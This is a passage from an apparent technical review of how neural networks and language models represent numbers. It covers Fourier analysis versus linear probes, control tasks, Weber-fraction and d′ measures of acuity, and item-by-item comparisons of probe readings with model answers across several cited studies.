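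### Why a Fourier peak is not enough

Fu, Zhou and colleagues prove a theorem about this gap. Take *N* numbers, where *T* divides *N*, and sort them into *T* classes by remainder. Let Φ<sub>*T*</sub> be the total Fourier power at period *T* and its harmonics, which are the shorter periods *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on. This power equals *N* times the variance of the class averages. The theorem has two parts:

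- If Φ<sub>*T*</sub> is zero, no linear probe can classify *n* mod *T* better than chance.
- However large Φ<sub>*T*</sub> is, there are embeddings with at least that much power for which every linear classifier stays within any chosen margin of chance.

According to the first part, nonzero power is necessary. If the power is zero, all the class averages coincide, and logistic regression, the probe used in the experiments, fits best with weights of zero. The first part's wording is slightly too strong for linear classifiers in general. For example, if 0 is at −1, 2 is at +1, and both 1 and 3 are at 0, the even and odd numbers have the same average, but a cut at 0.5 still classifies three of the four correctly. Perfect linear separation does require different averages, and therefore nonzero power.

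For the second part, they construct a one-dimensional embedding:

*e*(*n*) = *A* · (*n* mod *T*) + *B* · ⌊*n*/*T*⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With *T* = 10, *A* = 1 and *B* = 10, this gives *n* itself, the ordinary number line, along which the last digit repeatedly runs from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten intervals, and any long interval contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the best possible accuracy at classifying the last digit is 10.9%. Yet Φ<sub>10</sub> is 8,250, and stretching the line can make it arbitrarily large.

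The ordinary number line has a lot of power at period 10 but no peak there, because neighboring periods have about as much. Even a true peak can mislead when the data are noisy. Suppose that, along one direction, the averages for the ten last digits differ by half as much as numbers that share a last digit do. The Fourier transform pools all 1,000 numbers, so most of the noise cancels and the peaks are roughly 28 times the background. But a classifier has to place each number individually, and with that much noise the classes overlap heavily.

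Similarly, the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its best ratio of variation between classes to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward to its output, raised the LSTM's κ for the last digit to 39.

The dissociation matters less for large pretrained models. Fu, Zhou and colleagues tested eight, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and linear probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. A peak would have suggested the right conclusion for those models, but the probes were what established it.

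### Which accounts can be true together

A hidden state with thousands of entries can hold several representations of the same number along different directions. A rough logarithmic magnitude would be enough to distinguish 3,017 from 40, and digit circles would supply the exact digits. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the digit circles may exist alongside other representations.

The linear and logarithmic accounts conflict less than they appear to, since Zhu and colleagues' linear probe recovers the logarithm of the number. Values along one direction can't be both evenly and logarithmically spaced over a wide range. But AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the two spacings are hard to tell apart over a narrow range, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is almost straight.

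The digit-wise and periodic accounts agree on the last digit, since both place 27 at 252° on a circle of period 10. They differ on the tens digit. The digit-wise account places every number from 20 to 29 at 72°, while the periodic account has a feature of period 100 whose angle increases steadily from 72° for 20 to 104.4° for 29.

Probe accuracy can't distinguish a separate code for the tens digit from a feature with period 100. A linear probe can rotate the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, which puts every number closer to the position of its own tens digit than to that of any other. Without noise, the probe would then score 100% even if the model had no separate tens-digit code. Plotting the probe's angle against the number would distinguish the two, because a digit code should produce a staircase and a periodic feature should produce a steady slope.

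### When the probe learns the labels by itself

Cacioli's probe could fit 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, and even Llama 3's 1,000 single-token integers are few enough for such a probe to memorize arbitrary labels. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't rule out memorization, because a probe that has learned a label for 27 from "27 apples" can apply the same label to "27 chairs" without any information about magnitude.

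Levy and Geva avoided this by holding out numbers instead of sentences. Zhu and colleagues split their data by problem. There are only 90 two-digit numbers, and the training set had about 800 two-digit problems, so nearly every two-digit test number had already appeared in training. Such repeats would have been very rare among ten-digit numbers, so their result is more reliable for long numbers than for short ones.

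Numbers held out at random still have close neighbors in the training set. A stricter test leaves out a whole block, such as 600 to 699, or all numbers of one length.

Another remedy is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe in two steps. The researcher first gives each distinct word a random label, then relabels the whole dataset accordingly. For numbers, 27 might get the label 4 wherever it occurs. The same kind of probe then trains on these labels, and its selectivity, in the formula that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives, is

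selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Low selectivity means the probe could have succeeded by memorizing. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is one reason to start with a linear probe.

Control tasks have limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer, which can only guess on unseen words. Likewise, every probe will score at chance on random labels for held-out numbers, so the control is useful only when the same numbers appear in training and testing. High control accuracy can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74% on a control task, although another test had suggested that it learned little by itself.

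*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how few bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe that has to memorize the labels needs more bits, even if its final accuracy is high.

Researchers can also shuffle labels within groups to rule out a shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have exploited a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. For numbers, researchers could shuffle values among numerals of the same length to show how much of a probe's score comes from length alone.

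Remainders also provide a natural control. The label *n* mod 7 is as well defined as *n* mod 10, but on Llama-3-8B, Fu, Zhou and colleagues' probe scored 100 for mod 10 and −10, slightly below chance, for mod 7. The probe's flexibility can't explain this difference.

Finally, a researcher can train a probe on one format and test it on another. Levy and Geva trained digit probes for Llama 3 8B only on numerals, then applied them to the words from "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. A probe that had only memorized digit tokens would have had no basis for decoding the words. A failure to transfer would prove less, as with any failed probe, because the model may represent the two formats along different directions.

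## Measuring how sharp a number representation is

A sharp number representation separates numbers that are close together. A probe that never confuses 40 with 3,017 may still confuse 40 with 42. The distance between the average hidden states for two numbers is not enough to measure sharpness, because the scatter around those averages also matters. If both shrink to a tenth, the numbers are exactly as easy to separate as before.

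### The Weber fraction and the accuracy it predicts

The Weber fraction, *w*, comes from a simple model of an observer's errors, in which a picture of *n* dots produces a value on an internal logarithmic scale. The value is normally distributed with mean ln *n* (the natural logarithm of *n*) and standard deviation *w*. *How Humans Count* (Piazza and Izard, 2009) defines *w* this way and gives values of about 0.40 at age five, 0.25 at age ten and 0.15 in adults.

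Suppose the observer has to choose the larger of two numbers, *n₁* and *n₂*, and picks the one with the higher internal value. The difference between the two values averages ln(*n₂*/*n₁*). If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2*w*², so the difference has a standard deviation of √2·*w*. The choice is correct when the difference has the right sign, which happens with probability

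P = Φ(|ln(*n₂*/*n₁*)| / (√2·*w*))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

When 10 is compared with 12, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.182. With *w* = 0.1, dividing by 0.141 gives 1.29, and the predicted accuracy is about 90%. With *w* = 0.2, the result is 0.64, and the predicted accuracy is about 74%.

The formula can also convert accuracy into *w*. Suppose a probe has a *w* of 0.1, but the model picks the larger of 10 and 12 dots only 74% of the time. That accuracy corresponds to a *w* of 0.2, so the answers are half as precise as the probe. Researchers can then compare the two in the same units, which they can't do if they have only an average error in dots for the probe and a percentage correct for the answers.

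A single accuracy isn't enough to identify the reason for the gap, though. A model that compares the pictures with *w* = 0.1 on 60% of trials and guesses on the rest will also score 74%. An easy pair, such as 10 against 20, separates the two cases, because an observer with *w* = 0.2 is right 99% of the time and the model that sometimes guesses is right only 80%. Researchers should therefore fit *w* to accuracies at several ratios.

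The formula also assumes that the two internal values vary independently, which should be checked. If both numerals appear in one sentence and the context raises both values equally, the shift cancels out and the comparison will be more accurate than the formula predicts.

The formula also has to match the task. The same *w* gives quite different accuracies in three common tests:

| Test | Predicted accuracy | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.2 |
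|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the larger of two pictures, with 10 and 12 dots | Φ(ln 1.2 / (√2·*w*)) | 90% | 74% |
| Sort single pictures into 10s and 12s, with the cutoff midway | Φ(ln 1.2 / (2*w*)) | 82% | 68% |
| Judge whether a picture of 12 exceeds a fixed, noiseless 10 | Φ(ln 1.2 / *w*) | 97% | 82% |

It isn't always obvious which formula a published value of *w* is based on. Piazza and Izard say two numbers must differ by about 2*w* for an observer to tell them apart with roughly 95% confidence, so a *w* of 0.2 requires a difference like that between 10 and 14. The fixed-reference formula gives 95% for that pair, but the two-picture formula gives 88%. Forgetting the √2 when fitting a two-picture task makes *w* come out 41% too large.

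### Where the scatter comes from in a network

A brain's response to the same picture varies slightly each time. Most trained networks have no comparable noise, so the same input gives the same hidden state on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. A language model may answer a repeated question differently because the software draws each token at random according to the model's scores, but the hidden state behind the first token is the same each time.

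One picture of 12 dots and one of 14 would therefore give zero scatter, and the two numbers would look perfectly separable however close they were. To get a meaningful spread, researchers must vary everything except the number. They can change the sizes and positions of the dots, or put the numeral 27 into many different sentences. The "noise" is then the variation that these other properties cause along the probe's direction.

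This makes sharpness depend on the test set. Suppose the averages for 12 and 14 are 0.3 apart on the probe's scale. If all the dots are the same size, the standard deviation might be 0.1, so the averages are three standard deviations apart. If the dots vary in size, the standard deviation might be 0.2, so the averages are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, even though the network is the same.

*A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of black squares. In one network, *w* was 0.11 on pictures like those used in training. On new pictures in which all the squares had the same size, it ranged from about 0.12 to 0.16, depending on the size. D'Amato and colleagues refitted the readout to the new kind of picture but did not change the network.

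Human precision also varies with the pictures. Lasne, Piazza and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability of numerosity-evoked fMRI activity patterns in human intra-parietal cortex*, found an average *w* of 0.155 when dot size was constant across numbers and 0.172 when total area was constant. A comparison of two networks, or of a probe with a model's answers, therefore needs to use the same pictures for both.

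### Tuning width, separation and overlap

For units with a preferred number, researchers can measure the width of the tuning curve on a logarithmic axis. They fit the unit's average response to *n* dots with

*r*(*n*) = *b* + *a*·exp(−(ln *n* − ln *p*)² / (2σ²))

where *p* is the preferred number, *b* the baseline, *a* the height of the peak and σ the width. A unit with *p* = 14 and σ = 0.3 responds halfway between baseline and peak at about 10 and 20 dots. On an ordinary axis this curve looks lopsided, and units that prefer larger numbers have wider curves. Piazza and Izard describe this pattern in monkey neurons, whose tuning widths grow in proportion to the preferred number and closely match the spread of the monkeys' choices.

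Tuning width is a poor substitute for *w* because it describes average responses and leaves out their scatter. A very noisy unit with a narrow tuning curve may reveal little about the number. Monotonic units have no tuning width. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (Roitman, Brannon and Platt, 2007) reports neurons of this kind in monkeys, with responses graded across 2 to 32 items.

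A measure that works for any code is the separation of neighboring numbers,

*d′* = |*m₂* − *m₁*| / *s*

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the averages for two numbers along a chosen direction and *s* is their shared standard deviation. If the two standard deviations differ, researchers usually take the square root of the average variance. On a logarithmic line with constant noise, *d′* is ln(*n₂*/*n₁*)/*w*, which for 10 and 12 is 1.82 at *w* = 0.1 and 0.91 at *w* = 0.2. But *d′* doesn't require a logarithmic line. Researchers can calculate it for each pair of neighbors, which will reveal crowding among high counts that an average over all pairs would hide.

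The value of *d′* depends heavily on the direction along which it is measured. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, each with an independent standard deviation of 1, and the averages for two numbers lie 2 apart, then *d′* is 2 along the line between the averages. Dividing the same distance by the total spread over all the entries, which is 64, gives 0.03, which makes the numbers look inseparable even though a probe could separate them fairly well. As with preferred numbers, researchers should choose the direction on one set of inputs and measure *d′* on another.

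The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap. For distributions *p* and *q* it is

BC = ∫ √(*p*(*x*)·*q*(*x*)) d*x*

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, it equals exp(−*d′*²/8), so 10 and 12 have an overlap of 0.66 at *w* = 0.1 and 0.90 at *w* = 0.2. The overlap is not an error rate, since the best cutoff still sorts 82% of single pictures correctly when the overlap is 0.66.

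Since *d′* determines the overlap of bell curves of equal width, the coefficient adds information only when the curves differ in shape or width. For example, if two numbers have the same average but one scatters three times as widely, *d′* is 0 and the overlap is 0.77. The distributions differ, but a linear probe has no shift in the average to use. Researchers can also manipulate overlap inside a network, as Cho and colleagues did.

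### Why a high R² can mislead

Researchers who fit a probe often report its error or R², the share of variance that it explains:

R² = 1 − (variance of the errors) / (variance of the true values)

A wide range of numbers inflates R², just as it inflated the correlations for Zhu and colleagues' probes. In a hypothetical test set where the log₂ values have a standard deviation of 3 and the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 0.13, R² is 1 − 0.0169/9, or 0.998, which looks nearly perfect. But two numbers 10% apart differ by 0.1375 in log₂. Dividing that difference by √2 × 0.13 gives 0.75, so the probe orders the two numbers correctly only about 77% of the time.

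Multiplying an error in log₂ by ln 2, or 0.693, converts it to natural logarithms, so this probe has a *w* of 0.09, which is better than the typical human adult's. But R² barely changes when precision gets much worse. At an R² of 0.98, the same calculation gives a *w* of 0.29 and an accuracy of 59%, not far above guessing. Conversely, testing the first probe only on numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 20 would lower its R² to about 0.80, although its errors would be no larger.

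Average error in whole items has a similar weakness. D'Amato and colleagues' network was off by an average of 1.71 items on pictures of 1 to 50 squares, but by only 1.12 on pictures of 7 to 28 dots. Yet *w* was slightly worse for the dots, at 0.12 instead of 0.11. Errors grow with the number, so leaving out the largest numbers reduced the average error without making the representation sharper.

Probe error also reflects both imprecision and bias. A probe that always reads 20% too high makes large errors but can order every pair correctly. *Effects of perceptual variables on numerosity comparison in 5–6-year-olds and adults* measures the variability of people's judgments separately from any tendency to over- or underestimate.

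The opposite mistake can happen with probes such as ridge regression that pull their predictions toward the average. Suppose such a probe's predictions scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in natural logarithms, but the average predictions for 10 and 12 are only 0.09 apart instead of 0.18. The scatter alone would suggest a *w* of 0.1, but the effective *w* is 0.2. Calculating *d′* avoids this mistake because it uses the actual distance between the average predictions.

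### Neural and behavioral acuity in people

Expressing a representation and a behavior in the same unit is a practice that comes from neuroscience. Piazza, Izard and colleagues (2004), in *Tuning curves for approximate numerosity in the human intraparietal sulcus*, combined behavioral tests with brain imaging. In the scanner, participants saw a stream of pictures that all had, say, 16 dots, which reduces the response of neurons tuned to 16. Occasionally, a picture had a different number of dots, from half to twice as many. A region on each side of the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, responded to these changes, and the response grew with the ratio between the old and new numbers. Judgments of whether two numbers were the same also depended on the ratio.

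Researchers have to compare individuals to find out whether people with sharper representations make better judgments, because a shared dependence on ratio doesn't show this. *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI* argues that if some people have sharper tuning curves, their brain activity for different numbers should be easier to tell apart, and they should do better at comparing numbers.

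Lasne and colleagues tested this with 12 adults. They measured each person's *w* in a comparison task outside the scanner, dividing the fitted standard deviation by √2 because both pictures contribute noise. *w* averaged 0.15 and ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 across individuals. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots apart, two numbers at a time, from brain activity during a similar task.

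Average decoding accuracy was almost the same in early visual cortex (57.1%) and parietal cortex (56.7%), with chance at 50% for both. But only parietal accuracy was related to behavior. People with a smaller *w* tended to have more decodable parietal activity (*r* = −0.59), while the correlation for early visual activity was close to zero (*r* = −0.07). The correlation was strongest (*r* = −0.74) in a small area of the right parietal cortex.

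The result is a warning for anyone choosing a layer to probe, because a number can be decoded equally well from two places that are not equally related to the answers. But the evidence is thin. Two people with high *w* and poor decoding produced much of the correlation for the parietal cortex as a whole, although the correlation in the smaller area remained when they were excluded. With only 12 people, the difference between the parietal and early visual correlations could also be due to chance.

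Lasne and colleagues also describe a study by Kersey and Cantlon (2017) of children aged three to six. The study estimated a Weber fraction from brain responses to changes in number, so the neural and behavioral measures were in the same unit. The two were correlated in the right parietal region but not the left.

These studies rely on differences between people because the absolute values from a scanner aren't comparable with behavior. An observer with a *w* of 0.15 should sort single pictures of 8 and 13 dots with about 95% accuracy, far above the classifiers' 57%. But a scanner adds noise and blends the activity of many neurons into each measurement, so this gap doesn't show that people answer more precisely than their brains represent number. A probe of an artificial network uses exact values for every unit, so the absolute size of a gap is easier to interpret there if the probe is good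 enough.

Limits on discrimination are harder to compare than values of *w* because performance doesn't suddenly fall to chance beyond a limit. *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number* gives 9:10 as the finest ratio that adults master and 5:6 for six-year-olds. With *w* = 0.15, the two-picture formula predicts 69% accuracy for 9 against 10, which may or may not count as mastery.

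### Capacity and acuity in generative image models

D'Amato and colleagues varied how much information a network could store about a picture, then measured the network's number acuity. They used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector (here, 256 values) and reconstruct the image from it. A setting in the training objective controls the vector's capacity, which is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

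They trained networks at 14 capacities, from 50 to 5,000 nats, on 50,000 pictures of 1 to 50 black squares. The total area of the squares was roughly the same regardless of their number. They estimated that an ideal code would need about 511 nats to record the position and size of every square in a 50-square picture, so the smallest networks had to discard much of this information. The training objective did not include number.

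With the networks frozen, D'Amato and colleagues fitted one linear readout to estimate the number and another to judge whether it was above or below 25. They obtained *w* from the second task, using the fixed-reference formula. Both the estimation error and *w* fell steeply at first as capacity rose and then leveled off, following a power law with a constant added. At the two extremes they also trained networks with an added objective of estimating the number:

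| Capacity | Training objective | Average error, in squares | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nats | Reconstruction | 5.08 | 0.39 |
| 50 nats | Reconstruction and number | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 nats | Reconstruction | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 nats | Reconstruction and number | 0.80 | 0.05 |

D'Amato and colleagues attribute the poor acuity at 50 nats mainly to limited capacity. The table supports a large effect of capacity, but training on number also reduced *w*, by about a third at the low capacity and by more than half at the high one.

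Some of the scatter behind the higher *w* at 50 nats came from item size affecting the supposed number scale, rather than from less precise numbers. When all the squares in a picture were the same size, the readouts did badly on the small network's vectors, especially for very small squares. Networks with less capacity also relied more on size in a separate comparison task. A test set with only one item size could have hidden this effect. Networks with 300 to 1,000 nats came closest to human adults in how strongly number influenced the comparisons.

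Like Cho and colleagues, D'Amato and colleagues fitted the readouts themselves for the networks trained only on reconstruction. A sharper representation almost automatically makes such a readout more accurate, so the results can't show whether a network's own answers would improve too.

These networks do output something, a reconstructed image. D'Amato and colleagues fed the 5,000-nat network's reconstructions back into it and applied the same readouts without refitting them. The readouts were about as accurate as on the original pictures, so the reconstructions had kept most of the information about number. When they used the network to generate new pictures with a target number of squares, it was very accurate for small numbers but tended to produce too few squares for large ones.

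## Checking the probe against the answer, item by item

A probe and a model can be equally accurate and still get different items wrong. To find out whether the probe's readings match the model's answers, researchers have to record both for every item and compare each pair.

### Setting up the comparison

The probe and the model should get the same held-out items and the same prompt. If the hidden state comes from one prompt and the answer from another, a mismatch between the probe's output and the model's answer may only reflect the difference in wording.

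The hidden state also has to be one that the answer can depend on. Researchers usually probe the last token of the prompt, because the language head computes the first token of the answer from that token's final-layer state. A state from after the model has begun to reply is a poor choice, because the model's earlier output is part of its input and the state may already contain the answer.

Two-digit answers need extra care when the tokenizer splits them into two tokens. For 11, the last prompt state leads directly only to the first "1", and the model computes a new hidden state before it chooses the second digit. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5-32B a list of 11 items and supplied the first digit of the answer. The model then assigned a probability of 0.885 to 2, the wrong second digit, and 0.111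 to 1, the right one. A probe on the last token of the prompt would not have read the state where this mistake appeared.

### Counting joint successes and failures

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the probe is right on 900 and the answer is right on 600. These totals are compatible with very different patterns:

| | Unrelated errors | Answer right only where the probe is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 540 | 600 |
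| Only the probe right | 360 | 300 |
| Only the answer right | 60 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 100 |
| φ | 0 | 0.41 |

If the errors are unrelated, the answer is right 60% of the time whether or not the probe is, and 60% of 900 is 540. The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four counts from top to bottom, it is

φ = (*a·d* − *b·c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

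With these totals, φ can't exceed 0.41 because the model answers only 600 items correctly. Researchers should therefore compare each φ with the maximum possible for its totals rather than with 1.

The averages alone show only that the probe is right and the answer wrong on at least 300 items. Equal averages wouldn't show that the two are right on the same items. If each is right on 800 of 1,000 items, they could be right on the same 800, or they could have only 640 in common, as expected if their errors were unrelated.

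A positive φ can also be misleading, because some items are harder for both the probe and the model. Suppose 500 items are easy, and the probe and the answer are both right on all of them. On the other 500, which are hard, the probe is right 400 times and the answer 100 times, with unrelated errors. The totals are again 900 and 600, but φ is now 0.27, entirely because of the difference in difficulty. Large counts are usually harder than small ones, so researchers should calculate φ separately for each count.

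Comparing the probe's and the model's wrong numbers gives more information than scoring each reading as right or wrong. The two readings always agree when both are correct, but they have no such reason to agree when both are wrong. Researchers can subtract the true count from each reading and correlate the two errors among items with the same true count. The errors are related if, for example, the probe tends to read 13 on the same 14-dot pictures for which the model answers 13. The pictures may still be the cause, since two overlapping dots could make both readings too low.

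Ait Hou and colleagues published totals that allow this calculation for real models. They asked seven open models how many words a list contained, using 520 lists of 3 to 15 common words. Their probe was a ridge regression on the last layer, with its output rounded to a whole number. For Qwen 2.5-32B the totals work out as follows:

| | Lists |
|---|---|
| Both right | 349 |
| Only the probe right | 131 |
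| Only the answer right | 17 |
| Both wrong | 23 |

The resulting φ is 0.18, where the maximum would be about 0.45. Across the seven models, φ ranges from 0.01 to 0.18, so each probe's errors predicted its model's errors poorly.

Ait Hou and colleagues point out that the number of lists on which only the probe was right is close to what we would expect if the probe's errors and the model's were unrelated, so it is not special evidence. They rely instead on the probe's accuracy on the lists that the model got wrong, which was 85% to 96%. Always naming the most common count among those lists would give 11% to 26%.

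Of the 40 lists that the probe got wrong, the model answered 17 correctly, so the probe sometimes failed even when the model had the count. The model's accuracy averaged 70% but varied sharply with list length. In the main test it was always right on lists of 10 items but right only 5% of the time on lists of 11, because it often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one. Lists of 11, 13 and 15 words made up 69% of the cases in which only the probe was right.

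### Comparing numerals in different notations

In the numeral comparisons of Yuchi and colleagues, the gap between probes and answers averaged 39 percentage points. Their dataset had 11,200 pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, with 8,000 for training and 1,600 for the final test. The models always chose the larger numeral when both were in the same notation, so their difficulty was in comparing across notations.

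In Mistral 7B, the probe for a single number's magnitude had a typical error of about 2.3%. But across the models, comparing two such estimates was no better than guessing when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Another probe, which read the last token of the prompt and directly predicted which number was larger, was usually better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven models. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that those four models carry out the comparison internally. But a linear probe could in principle do part of the comparison itself, by subtracting one magnitude from the other if both are present at the last token.

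The table gives the accuracy of these direct comparison probes and of the models' answers, in percent. The last two columns come from the fine-tuning experiment described below.

| Model | Probe | Answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
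| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The probes used the bare question, but the models answered after seeing one worked example, in which the larger number came second. Llama-2 and Mistral chose the second number almost every time. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2 always chose the first.

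Llama-2's 50.8% therefore mostly reflects how often the larger number came second. An item-by-item table for this model would give a φ near zero no matter how well its hidden states represented the numbers. Every model improved when given up to five examples that alternated the larger number's position, but the open models stayed close to chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%.

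The magnitude probes also transferred poorly between notations. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained 56% of the variance when tested on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on decimals. A probe trained on both explained more than 99.8%. Some direction in Mistral's hidden states therefore works for both notations, but the probes trained on only one notation did not find it. On numbers in real scientific papers, the typical error rose from 2.3% to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% figure to probes that had overfitted to a very specific prompt.

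Models with more accurate probes did not reliably give more accurate answers. Llama-2, for example, had the second-best probe but the second-worst answers. The correlation between the first two columns of the table is about 0.45, and with only seven models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.45 to 0.90.

Yuchi and colleagues found a strong correlation when they instead averaged probe accuracy over the first three layers, where it is still low. They speculate that early representations matter more because later layers can still use them. This is plausible, but with seven models and dozens of layers, probe accuracy in some group of layers could correlate strongly with the answers by chance. Llama-2 and Mistral also complicate the comparison, since their scores mostly reflected a tendency to copy a position.

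To test whether the link is causal, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 8,000 training pairs, first in the usual way and then with the comparison probe's loss added to the training objective. Adding the probe loss raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. About half of that gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama-3.1 made about 10 more errors in 1,600 questions, which could easily be chance.

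Yuchi and colleagues conclude that improving how models represent numbers internally improves the answers they can learn to give. The experiment gives only modest support for this, because the probe loss trains the model on the same comparisons with the same labels as the main task, and so may have worked as extra training. Adding a loss for the magnitude probes did not help, perhaps because those probes were already accurate. The gain from the first loss therefore can't be credited to a more precise representation of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether changing the hidden states while the model answers would change its answers.

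### Counting repetitions in video

Khoshnoodi and Bargal made a stricter comparison in their study of exercise videos. The probe's estimate and the model's answer came from the same frames, the same run of the model and the same final-layer hidden state. They tested two models on about 10,000 clips, split equally among counts from 1 to 20. The table gives the average error, measured in repetitions.

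| True count | Cosmos-Reason2 answer | Cosmos-Reason2 probe | Qwen3-VL answer | Qwen3-VL probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 1.91 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| 7 to 13 | 3.20 | 2.99 | 6.97 | 3.23 |
| 14 to 20 | 6.35 | 2.75 | 13.43 | 3.54 |
| All | 3.91 | 2.49 | 7.88 | 3.05 |

Most of the gap comes from high counts. For Cosmos-Reason2 on counts of 7 to 13, the answer was within one repetition of the true count slightly more often than the probe was (40.7% against 39.7%). The probe gave the exact count for only about 25% of clips, and the answer did so for about 13%, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the model usually represents the right count but gives a different answer.

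On the same clips, the Cosmos-Reason2 probe was closer to the truth than the model's answer by an average of 1.42 repetitions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.29 to 1.54. That interval is probably too narrow, because Khoshnoodi and Bargal calculated it by resampling individual clips, many of which overlap or come from the same source video. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain if whole videos were resampled. Pairing the results by clip makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but the average paired difference equals the difference between the two averages, so it doesn't show whether the probe and the answer fail on the same clips.

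Duration doesn't explain the gap between the probe's accuracy and the answer's. Clips with more repetitions tend to last longer, so the probe might have been reading duration, and Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested this in several ways. A predictor that used only duration was off by an average of 57% of the true count, while the Cosmos-Reason2 probe was off by 30%. Among clips with durations in the same two-second range, the probe's average error was 2.87 repetitions and the answer's was 4.59.

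They also made 10,000 artificial clips in which, for example, a disc flashes between 1 and 20 times. On these, the Cosmos-Reason2 probe was off by 0.62 on average, while the answer was off by 7.75. Every clip lasts four seconds, so duration gives no clue to the count, but the flashes get faster as the count rises. The models also received only about 16 frames per clip, so in a clip with 20 flashes, at least 4 had no frame of their own. Yet for counts of 14 to 20, the probes were within one of the truth more than 90% of the time. The probes may have relied on the rhythm or the pattern of frames that goes with each count, which carries information about the count but doesn't show that the model had tallied the flashes. The exercise clips are better evidence of tallying, because their speed varies and Cosmos-Reason2 typically received 57 frames.

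The models' answers might have clustered on a few numbers partly because two-digit numbers take more than one token. To test this, Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the models' scores for the words from "one" to "twenty", each of which is a single token. The answers still clustered, on "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and on "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2. In their ordinary answers, the models tended to give numbers more often when the words for them are more common in text, with a moderate correlation of 0.41.

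Such habits make a constant answer a useful baseline. On clips spread evenly from 1 to 20, always answering 10 gives an average error of 5.0. Qwen3-VL's answers had a larger average error, 7.88. Both probes beat the constant answer. That is a harder test than beating the probe with shuffled labels, which had an average error of 6.57. Preferred numbers also distort an item-by-item table. A model that always answers 10 will be right on every clip with 10 repetitions, and a good probe will often be right on the same clips, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the count.

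### High counts that are decodable but crowded

In *Count Me If You Can* (2026), Bai and Mehrotra studied two language models with about 30 billion parameters each. At high counts, a linear probe could still recover the count when the model answered incorrectly, even though the average hidden states for neighboring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for neighboring low counts.

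These two findings are compatible. Suppose neighboring low counts have a *d′* of 6, so that a cutoff sorts them correctly 99.9% of the time. If the gap between their averages shrinks to a sixth and the scatter stays the same, *d′* falls to 1 and the accuracy to 69%. A probe would still do much better than chance, and it could have a high R² over a wide range of counts.

Ordinary compression might also explain crowding of this size. On a logarithmic number line, 15 and 16 are about 4.5 times closer together than 3 and 4. Bai and Mehrotra describe a more abrupt change, in which large counts become compressed and unstable near the final layers. They also found that suppressing parts of the late layers improved accuracy on high counts by up to 20% while preserving it on low ones. They attribute the high-count errors to both the shape of the representation and how the last layers use it.

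The probe isn't always more accurate than the model's answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count repeated symbols in sequences of increasing length. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

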